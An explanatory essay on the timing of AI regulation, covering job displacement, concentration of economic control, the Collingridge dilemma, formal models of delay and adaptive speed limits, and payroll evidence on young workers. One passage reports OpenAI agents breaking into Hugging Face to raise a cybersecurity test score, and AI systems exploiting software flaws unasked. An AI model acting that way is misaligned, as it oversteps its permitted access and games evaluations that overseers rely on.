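# When Governments Should Regulate AI Developers: Job Displacement, Economic Control and the Cost of Acting Late

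## What is being timed, and why timing is hard

AI regulation consists of the rules and policies governments use to try to limit the harms of artificial intelligence. Some apply to the people and businesses that use AI. The more contested ones apply to frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train the most capable general AI models. A general model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a customer's complaint without being designed separately for each task, so one company's product can affect many occupations at once.

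Much of the economic case for such rules rests on job displacement, which means workers losing their jobs because AI does the work. It does not include workers who keep their jobs but do different tasks. Widespread displacement would probably lower the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. An economy can grow while its labour share falls, and then most of the growth goes to whoever owns the firms and the machines. If that went far enough, economic control would become concentrated, meaning that a few firms or people would control so much production and income that others, including governments, would depend on them.

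Other arguments for regulation look further ahead, to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual account is that it would arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors and humans become less involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, adding that the outcome was not inevitable. Outside critics doubted that it was close, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

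### Safety rules, labour measures and ownership measures

Calls to "regulate AI" cover policies that have little in common except the technology, so an argument for delaying one may not apply to another.

Safety rules bind the developer. The mildest make a company disclose its safety procedures and report incidents. Stricter ones require tests before release, or a licence to train large models at all, and the strictest halts development. Governments need to know what danger a rule is meant to prevent, since nobody can write a useful test for a danger whose form is still a guess. A testing law can also come too late to affect a model if it takes effect even a month after the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that nobody can recall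 a model after such a release.

Labour measures, such as income support, taxes on automation and subsidies for employers who keep their staff, deal with what happens to workers and don't regulate the model itself. The best time to introduce them varies. A subsidy for keeping staff is useful only before they are laid off, while income support can begin afterwards if a system for paying it already exists. Starting too soon costs money and may reduce efficiency. A government can probably end a payment scheme more easily than a licensing regime that an industry has organised itself around, though voters tend to defend payments once they receive them.

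Competition law, taxes on profits and capital, and public stakes in AI companies address ownership and market power. The deadline for adopting them depends on how strong the state is relative to the firms. Unemployment figures are a poor guide to that balance, because a company could become indispensable to an economy in which nearly everyone still had a job. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us". He compared it with South Korea, where, by his rough recollection, 30 families own companies responsible for about 60% of GDP.

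Ball also saw that these policies can work against one another. He thought openly published models might limit the power of the largest companies, because they spread the ability to build AI. A safety rule that made open publication impractical would remove that limit, so a government that rushed its safety rules out of fear of rogue AI could make the ownership problem worse.

### The Collingridge dilemma

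David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires somebody to know that they exist or are coming while it is still possible to change the technology, which is seldom the case. Early on, a government could change the technology but knows too little to justify doing so. Later it knows enough, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

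*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol, so any rule would have been a guess. By the time the effects were obvious, so many other things relied on the car as it was that changing it meant changing them too.

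Car exhaust is an example of late control. Regulators understood the pollutants well, but *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how the cleanup usually began only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, when it faced opposition from economic and political interests that had grown up around the product. Late control can also lead to many deaths. The article cites estimates that American coal-fired power stations caused 23,600 deaths from respiratory illness in 2004 and, after tighter controls, still caused 13,200 in 2010.

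Technology can be controlled, although the dilemma, read literally, implies that it can't. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation in which control mostly lagged at first and then caught up. Control worked best where the mechanism of harm was familiar, even if the technology was new, or where engineers could build precaution into a small number of competently run facilities, as with nuclear power. It worked worst where the mechanism of harm was new, where the harm depended on how people and institutions respond, or where the capabilities were diffuse and hard to define.

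AI looks like a mixture of these. Its effect on jobs depends heavily on what employers do with it, so that effect is one of the hard cases. But frontier training still takes place at a few companies with very large computing centres, which makes it closer to nuclear power than to cars. The record is also comforting only if nothing irreversible happens while the rules catch up.

Collingridge gave up on prediction and advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo. He treated keeping one's options open as the same advice. Economists call the gain from keeping options open "option value", and formal models of waiting try to quantify it. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that early in a technology's life nobody can say how much of this flexibility is worth paying for. In 1908, for example, the cost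 of monitoring air pollution was as unforeseeable as the pollution.

That seems right, but it applies most strongly when people know almost nothing about a technology, and Croy doubts that such ignorance is common. The electric car of 1990 was new too, yet people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the petrol car's. AI in 2026 is also an intermediate case. Its usefulness for hacking is a demonstrated danger, but economists still disagree about its eventual effect on employment. A government can therefore know enough about AI to justify one measure but too little to justify another.

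### Why AI sharpens the dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call AI's version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench a useless measure, while waiting leaves society exposed. According to their report, which draws on evidence from before December 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Models have since far exceeded that figure.

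Legislation keeps a different pace. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, points out that models could hardly produce one sensible line of software four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the big AI developers, while Congress can need several years to pass a law. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he has a stake in which rules come and when.)

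Writers on technology call this lag the pacing problem, and Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of it. The two are worth distinguishing, because a parliament that could legislate in a week would have no pacing problem but would still not know what to write while a technology was young. When a technology develops quickly, there is less time between the first clear evidence of harm and the point at which change becomes expensive. With AI, that time may be shorter than the time it takes to pass a law. This is only a possibility, because businesses usually adopt a technology more slowly than laboratories improve it.

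Writing rules too early also causes problems, as Anthropic found with its own safety policies. Amodei reports that when the company set a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that mattered very little tended to take up most of the compliance effort (he loosely puts it at 95%), while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. Legislatures find it much harder than companies to rewrite their rules. For this reason, he thought disclosure rules suited the uncertainty of 2023 and 2024, but he now considers the risks definite enough for binding tests.

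As of December 2026, nobody has built a superintelligence, but AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the work of building their successors, under human direction. They can find and exploit software flaws well enough to endanger banks and critical infrastructure, and sometimes they do it unasked. In mid-2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused some model training afterwards. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. It also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026).

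### Three claims about when to act

The argument over timing comes down largely to three claims:

- Governments should act before job displacement and the concentration of economic control set in.
- A laboratory racing toward superintelligence could make later intervention infeasible. Later intervention means regulation that begins only after serious harm is visible.
- Abrupt regulation would harm economies that depend on AI. Dependence means that output, investment or essential services would fall if a government suddenly restricted it.

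In July 2026, more than 200 economists and researchers signed "We Must Act Now", a statement in favor of acting before the damage occurs, as HRD's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* reported. The warning about a race comes partly from inside the laboratories. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, expressed the economic worry when he said that stopping AI progress "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", as Bove (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*.

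Others oppose acting early. Ball told Wiblin in 2025 that nobody could govern the technology before better understanding its shape and economics, and that big early steps might lock in the wrong arrangement. A year later, by then at OpenAI, he wrote that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He had always argued for waiting until the problem took shape, so this was not a full reversal. In the same article, the US Treasury Secretary rejected a pause because China would not pause either. That objection concerns whether one country could slow a race by acting alone, and it doesn't apply to labour measures.

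Sacks meant his remark as a reason to leave AI alone, but the number behind it is less certain than it sounds. He attributed 75% of US growth in the first quarter of 2026 to AI. Bove traces a similar figure to investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development, which contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2% growth. Those categories include spending unrelated to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* attributes a little over one percentage point of growth to AI investment and the consumer spending encouraged by the stock boom combined, and leaves open how much of the investment is spent on imports.

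If Sacks is right that a sudden stop would do that much damage now, though, a government has a reason to hold back. But the economy will presumably depend more on AI in 2028 than it does today, so the same stop would do more damage then. A government that thinks it may ever need restrictions therefore has a reason to start soon with mild ones and to give long notice of anything stricter.

The choice between these readings depends on how much of the harm comes from suddenness and how much from restriction of any kind. Early rules with plenty of warning avoid most of the loss if suddenness causes most of the harm, but they only bring the loss forward if investors would flee any binding rule. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its delay, so at least not every slowdown drives investors away. This is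 thin evidence, since a short pause that one company chose is a poor guide to how investors would react to a rule that bound all companies.

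## Weighing action now against waiting for evidence

A choice is irreversible when nobody can undo it later without unacceptable expense or disruption. If better information is on its way, a government may do better to delay such a choice, because it can then act on what it learns. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value, and it exists even for a government that doesn't mind risk. There is no option value if nobody learns anything in the meantime, and there is little if mistakes are easy to correct.

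Both sides of the argument over AI can appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open, but they mean opposite things by "wait for more evidence". People who fear the technology want to delay it so that society can still decline it, while those who fear bad laws want to delay regulation so that legislators can still write a better law. Economists who model the problem have mostly studied delaying the technology, and they usually assume that a government can lift a restriction whenever it likes.

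### A worked example

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new technology now or hold it back for one period. The numbers are invented. If the technology is harmless, it yields 10 in each of two periods. There is a 0.2 probability that it is harmful, which everybody discovers at the end of the first period. If the government then stops it, the total loss is 10. If the government tries and fails, the total loss is 100. Let q be the chance that later intervention works. Deploying now is worth

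0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × (10q + 100(1 − q)) = −4 + 18q.

Now suppose the government waits, and researchers find out during the first period whether the technology is harmful. The government will then allow it only if it is harmless, and only one period of income will remain, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Deploying immediately is better if −4 + 18q is more than 8, which means q must exceed 2/3.

Waiting costs 8 in expected income and avoids an expected loss of 20 − 18q, where q is the probability that later intervention works. If later intervention is certain to work, the avoided loss is 2, so waiting costs more than it saves, even with a one-in-five chance of harm. If later intervention is certain to fail, the avoided loss is 20.

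The answer is also very sensitive to the probability of harm. If harm is 10% likely instead of 20%, deployment is the better choice whenever q exceeds 0.11. At 30%, q must exceed 0.85, and at 50% no value of q is high enough. Two people who agree on every other number can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one thinks harm is 10% likely and the other thinks it is 30% likely.

So far we have assumed that the truth comes out whether or not anybody uses the technology. Suppose instead that people can learn it only through deployment. A government that waits then knows no more in the second period than in the first. Deploying then would carry at least the same risk for half the income, so the only real alternative to deploying now is never deploying, which is worth 0. The minimum q that justifies deploying now falls from 0.67 to 0.22. At q = 0.5, deploying now is worth 5, which is less than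 waiting would be worth if the truth came out anyway, but more than never deploying.

A late rule may also do damage because people and businesses already rely on the technology. If this disruption causes a loss of D, stopping a harmful technology late causes a total loss of 10 + D, and deployment is worth −4 + 18q − 0.2qD. If waiting does provide evidence and q is 0.9, waiting is better than deploying once D exceeds about 23. Once D exceeds 30, it is better even if later intervention is certain to work.

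When D exceeds 90, stopping the harmful technology costs more than the 100 it would cost to leave it alone, so a government would not enforce the rule. Companies can do the same calculation, so they will not believe a government that promises enforcement. Deployment is then worth −4, even if the government has strong legal powers on paper.

The values of q and D for AI depend on how a race between laboratories would go and how much the economy comes to rely on AI systems. The example also treats deployment as a single yes-or-no decision, but AI is already widely used, and current decisions are about how much further and faster to deploy it. The published models account for this, though each makes strong assumptions about how people learn.

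### If waiting teaches

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the main formal case for delay. In its model, each of many sectors can use an old, safe technology or a new one that improves faster. Society begins with a belief, μ, that the new technology will at some point turn out to have many harmful uses, an event the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year. Each sector using the new technology then suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and with probability η cannot switch back to the old one. The paper's examples of damage include disinformation, cyberattacks and mass unemployment.

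Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Suppose they start out believing there is a 20% chance (μ) that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, and that such a disaster would arrive at a rate (λ) of 0.05 per year. After 20 quiet years, μ falls to about 8%. A planner who cares about everybody should let a sector adopt the technology once this year's gain is larger than μ × λ × η times the loss the sector would suffer from being stuck with it after a disaster, where η is the probability of being stuck. As μ falls and the technology improves, every sector eventually adopts it, starting with the least dangerous. Adoption is typically slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

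Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate how slow this could be. They use the values of μ and λ above, damages of one to five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot go back to the old technology. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

The better technology should take longer for two reasons. The damage grows along with the capability, and fast growth puts most of the technology's value in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses little of it. The extra caution applies to the dangerous sectors, which the faster technology reaches much later than the slower one does. But it enters its first sector sooner, after about nine years compared with about 18 for the slower technology, if one puts the same numbers into their formula.

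These decades depend on the model's assumptions and shouldn't be read as a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so using it brings no gain in the first years. They got the 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser harms. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the benefit, their result about growth reverses, and a faster-growing technology should spread faster. They also point out that these parameters are very uncertain.

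Another limit matters more for rules on frontier developers. The model assumes that the technology improves at the same pace no matter how few sectors use it. Real developers fund research partly with money from customers, so slower adoption would probably slow the technology too. The model is useful for deciding when hospitals or schools should adopt AI, but much less useful for deciding whether to restrict the training of new systems.

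In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that is very harmful to society can be quite safe for the firm. AI disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax on the technology slows adoption in every sector but leaves the order the same. Regulators can change the order by banning the technology in only the most dangerous sectors until a set date, and Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind is always better than no regulation.

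### If only use teaches

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks this case for delay assumes that knowledge accumulates whether or not anybody uses the technology. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) uses the term "lab learning" for what Acemoglu and Lensman describe, and compares it with learning by doing, where harms come to light only when people use AI in earnest.

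His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b per unit of adoption, and if it is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The government starts with a belief μ that AI is harmful. If it is, the chance that the harm comes to light in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so a country that adopts nothing learns nothing. When adoption is reversible, adopting fully in the first period is worth

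b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is the weight that the government gives to the second period. The last term is the value of continuing with AI only if it has proved harmless. Take b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A government that could never learn anything should allow AI only if it thinks harm is less than 25% likely. With learning by doing, it should allow AI up to about 39%. Between those figures it expects to lose in the first period and accepts the loss in order to find out.

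If adoption is irreversible, the advice depends on what the government already believes. An optimist, who would otherwise have allowed everything, should slow down, because a mistake would now be permanent. A moderate pessimist, who would otherwise have allowed nothing, should permit some use in order to learn. Gans sets out how learning changes first-period adoption, compared with a government that cannot learn:

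| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a moderate pessimist |
| In the laboratory, as time passes | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans's assumption looks like the better one for effects on jobs. A laboratory can measure whether a model can do an accountant's tasks, but not whether firms will dismiss their accountants or give them more clients. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real use. By contrast, testers can learn a good deal about hacking and help with weapons before release, and learning about them through real use could mean learning from an attack.

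Even for jobs, Gans assumes that the evidence arrives promptly. In his model, full adoption in the first period resolves the uncertainty before the second begins, although he notes that the result still holds if adoption resolves only enough to change the government's decision. If firms take years to reorganise after they adopt AI, or if the data are too noisy to interpret, early adoption yields less information than the model implies, and the economy becomes more dependent on AI in the meantime.

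Gans also considers government spending in the meantime on social security, retraining and cybersecurity, which would reduce d, the damage if AI proves harmful. In the reversible case, this weakens the argument for rushing adoption in order to learn, because discovering a harm is less useful if society can already cope with it. He also suggests funding research into designs that the market neglects, so that regulators have an alternative if they find that the dominant kind of AI is harmful. With nuclear power, early choices driven by military needs narrowed the options.

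Limited release is a middle course between rushing and waiting. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer who can release an AI system to everybody at once or to a small group first. A larger group is more likely to reveal whether the system does harm, but it also exposes more people to any harm. When uncertainty is low, the regulator should allow general release. When uncertainty is high, the regulator should cap the number of users in the first period, then either approve the system or make the developer withdraw it. They cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations as a real case of limited release.

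In the model, a cap on users works better than a tax because developers and regulators disagree about the danger. A tax on actual harm does too little, since an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much of it. The regulator could correct for this by charging optimists more, but then every developer would pretend to be worried. A cap avoids the problem because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator. Each one therefore releases as widely as the cap allows, and the regulator doesn't need to find out what any of them really believes.

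This ranking of policies is not very stable. When Guerreiro and colleagues first circulated the paper in 2023, they concluded that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough. Testing combined with liability, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause, came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap. In the 2026 version, testing followed by approval reaches the best outcome without liability. In a related paper, Gans finds that in many scenarios, liability and other rules that apply after harm occurs do better than advance restrictions. His finding is less persuasive for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

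Limited release has two weaknesses. A trial can show what a system does to its users, but a trial with 1% of firms would show little about wages or employment across an economy. A trial also works only if the regulator can end it. Guerreiro and colleagues consider the special case of an irreversible release, where a trial has no use. In that case, the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. This applies to models whose weights the developer publishes.

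### An adaptive speed limit

AI developers and governments learn both through use and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. A company chooses a level of technology, ℓ(t), at each date t. The level could stand for how powerful its systems are or how widely it deploys them. The company can raise the level or hold it steady but can never lower it, so any increase is irreversible. The technology is either good or bad, and a higher level means larger gains for society if it is good and larger losses if it is bad. News about which it is may arrive when the level rises, when time passes, or only after enough of both.

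The government is at a disadvantage because the company may know more and has different goals. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company is more eager to take risks than society is, either because others bear some of the losses or because the company gets a disproportionate share of the gains.

An adaptive speed limit is a cap, c(t), on the level the company may reach by date t. The company can do as it likes below the cap and pays nothing, but it may not go above it. The government sets the cap by working out how fast it would raise the level if it ran the company itself with only the information it has. The cap rises sooner after good news and stays where it is after bad news.

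Any rule the government might choose has a worst case, which is the combination of company knowledge and company motives that would turn out worst for society under that rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in Theorem 1 that no rule does better in its worst case than the adaptive speed limit does in its own.

The proof first sets a ceiling on what any rule can guarantee. If the company knows nothing that the government doesn't, no rule can do better than the government steering the technology itself. The proof then shows that the speed limit always does at least this well. If the company goes as fast as the cap allows, society gets the path the government would have chosen. If the company goes more slowly, it must have seen bad news or think it worth waiting for more information. Since the company is more willing to gamble than society is, anything that makes it hold back is also a good enough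 reason for society to want it to.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's Theorem 2 is about whether the government will keep to its rule. A rule is time-consistent if, at every later date and whatever has happened by then, the government cannot replace the rest of the rule with one that would never be worse and would sometimes be better. They prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule among those that give the best guarantee against both unknown knowledge and unknown motives.

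Other rules with the same guarantee fail because the government will later not want to do what it announced. Suppose it promises to reward the company for moving up towards the cap. It will later want to cancel the reward, since the company would be more willing to stop on seeing bad news if there were no reward. The company can foresee this and will change its behaviour in advance. The unenforceable ban in the worked example, where D was above 90, is a cruder case of the same problem.

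A speed limit also avoids most of the problem of D, because it delays moves to a higher level but never requires anyone to return to a lower one. Businesses would keep everything they already use. Staying at the current level would still have costs, especially for investors who had paid for growth.

This is not yet a finished policy, for several reasons. It gives the best worst-case outcome, not the best average one, and a government that knew a lot about a company could design a policy better suited to it. The model includes only one company, so it leaves out the risk that a rival overtakes a company that complies. It also assumes that the government can measure the level perfectly, enforce the cap absolutely and keep the same aims throughout, while real governments change at elections and listen to lobbyists. Theorem 2 shows that a government with constant aims would not change its plan,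 but it does not show that the rule would survive political change.

The theorems don't give a starting date either. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, since people learned a lot from further scaling and it caused no significant harm. They accept that AI may still be some way from needing such a policy, and they leave democratic debate to decide where to set the limits and who should enforce them.

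According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), Amodei has since proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the 14-day wait that Anthropic already applies to itself. Such a wait would slow development, but it would be adaptive in Koh and Sanguanmoo's sense only if it grew longer when tests found problems.

### If the rule is what cannot be undone

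In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the cap changes as soon as good news arrives, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's, the planner lets a sector adopt the technology as soon as the calculation favors it. Dean Ball doubts that real laws adjust this readily. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview, so he fears locking in the wrong arrangement.

Ball thinks an early law could lock in the wrong regulatory tool. His main example is the compute threshold, which applies a law only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, usually 10^26 operations. He expects such thresholds to age badly and, according to Wiblin, would rather regulate companies than models. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, partly because of its threshold and partly because its liability rules seemed premature. In 2025 he supported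 its milder successor, SB 53, although it also had the threshold, "despite my best efforts", as he put it. This is modest evidence for his theory, since the threshold carried over from a failed bill into the next one.

An early law could also assume the wrong technology. Ball points out that AI systems might keep learning after release in two ways. They might just hold more and more text in memory, in which case the rules for today's systems would mostly still fit. Or they might continuously change their own weights, which would create different risks and call for different rules. In September 2025, he didn't want the law to assume either.

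The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) calls it a fallacy to think that early rules can prevent the problems of a complex technology, because choices made in ignorance constrain later ones. An article in Lawfare treats premature regulation as more damaging than continued study.

To include this in the worked example, let r be the chance that a restriction, once adopted, stays in force even after the technology proves harmless. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − r), and deployment is the better choice if q exceeds (12 − 8r)/18. With r at 0.5, the threshold for q falls from 0.67 to 0.44. If the restriction is certain to be permanent, waiting is worth nothing because the government cannot act on what it learns, and the threshold is 0.22, the same as when the government learned nothing by waiting. At q = 0.5, a government should prefer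 to deploy if it thinks r is above 3/8.

Ball's argument is strong against restrictions that hold the whole technology back. But it depends on laws being harder to reverse than the harm, which varies with the law and the harm. Repealing a bad threshold is at least possible, unlike recalling published model weights. Licensing supports Ball's argument better, because the licensed companies would have good reason to defend the system.

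Ball also says that little was lost when SB 1047 failed, because no catastrophe followed that the bill would have prevented. That is true of the period he was describing, but it is weak evidence that rejecting the bill was a good decision, since a decision with a 20% chance of disaster still turns out well four times out of five.

In the interview, Wiblin put the opposite case to Ball. If governments wait until a danger is obvious, they may not have time to set up the institutions to deal with it. Early rules give officials practice and let them correct mistakes year by year, and there may never be a calm moment when the facts are clear. Ball replied that democratic government is meant to be reactive, but he made exceptions for well-defined threats. Quantum computers, for example, would break existing encryption, and the remedy is well known, so governments were right to start on it early.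 He put biosecurity and cybersecurity in roughly the same class.

By that standard, a pause on recursive self-improvement, as usually described, is a poor candidate for early law. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether such a pause would cover a programmer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. He describes himself as cautious about new regulation, but people who favor it would face the same problem.

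Some early rules don't delay the technology. Suppose a mild rule permanently takes 1 from the technology's yield of 10 in each period. If the technology is harmless, the rule wastes 2, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Each percentage point that the rule adds to q, the chance of successful later intervention, is worth 0.18. For a government that means to allow the technology anyway, even a permanent burden of this size is worth accepting if it raises q by more than about nine percentage points. A rule that doesn't raise q only wastes yield, and a permanent one does so in every period.

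*Radical Optionality*, a 2026 proposal, similarly argues that governments should build up their capacity now, as an answer to the dilemma of acting too early or too late. The newsletter Import AI (2026) lists its measures, which include requirements for companies to publish information and report to a government agency, auditors to check what they report, protection for whistleblowers, information-sharing between governments, and definitions that officials can adjust. Most of these would let a government find out sooner that something was wrong, which ought to raise q, and none requires it to decide now how dangerous AI is.

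They still have Ball's problem. He also worries about the wrong institutions, such as a regulator that the AI companies come to control, and an agency with staff and a budget is harder to abolish than a reporting form. Adjustable definitions also make planning harder, because a company planning a data centre years ahead can't know what the rule will require when the centre opens. And an official who can tighten a definition without new legislation can also loosen it under pressure.

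## Reading the evidence on job losses

As of December 2026, AI has not caused job losses large enough to show up in the national totals of the United States, the country most of the research covers. It has probably made it harder for people in their early twenties to get hired for some kinds of office work, though researchers disagree about how much harder. That alone doesn't call for emergency measures, but whether a government can safely wait depends on how soon anyone would notice something worse.

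### Young workers in exposed jobs

Most of the evidence of harm comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later, uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. Its main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month.

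The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026. Exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks people could do at least twice as fast with a language model. Across all ages, employment at the firms studied grew by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

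The 19% is easy to misread. Of every 100 people aged 22 to 25 at these firms in November 2022, about 57 worked in the two most exposed groups. By June 2026 that number had fallen to about 51, while the number in other occupations had risen from 43 to 47, for a total of 98. Some of the extra four may be people who would otherwise have taken an exposed job. If so, the comparison counts them twice, as a loss in the exposed groups and as growth in the other occupations.

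The decline also comes from employers hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the rate of leaving fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. Strictly speaking, this is not job displacement, since the people affected never had the jobs. It could still do them lasting harm if they miss the years in which they would have learned a profession.

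Some details suggest that AI is causing the declines, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, and don't appear where people mostly use it as an aid. They are also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most.

Interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation, since they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Remote work is another, because it may make firms less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for both, and for the share of graduates in each occupation. The table gives their estimates of how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth.

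| Adjustment | Gap since November 2022 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of graduates | 9 |
| All three | 8 (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the unadjusted figure of 18 is closer to the truth. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the unadjusted figure includes that effect as well as AI's, and the adjusted figure of 9 is closer. The interest-rate adjustment may also miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work, because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods.

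A more serious doubt is whether ADP's clients resemble the rest of the economy. They are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points and indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points) and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of this difference. The decline in white-collar industries therefore looks real, but the evidence does not support applying the 19% figure to all young Americans.

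The headline number has also changed. The 2025 version led with a 13% decline, adjusted for other changes at each firm. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) acknowledges that such estimates became more sensitive to choices of method after the researchers improved their data. The researchers now lead with the simpler comparison.

### Unemployment among exposed workers

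In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic looked for unemployment because they reasoned that serious harm from AI should usually include a period in which people want work and can't find it. Their measure of exposure counts only tasks that people already use Claude for at work, and gives full weight to those Claude does automatically. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose jobs had no measurable exposure.

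The difference in unemployment between these groups has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a decline that is only just statistically significant. Older workers had no such decline. Some young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to college.

The method can detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate relative to the other group's. It would easily detect a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, which would double the exposed group's rate from 3% to 6%. But the exposed group is a quarter of the American labour force, or roughly 43 million people, so about 400,000 of them could become unemployed before the method detected the change.

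The paper's measure of exposure is also limited because it covers only Claude. People used Claude for 33% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while a language model could in theory have sped up 94%. The authors expect use to catch up with what is possible, so the absence of an effect so far is weak evidence about what will happen when it does.

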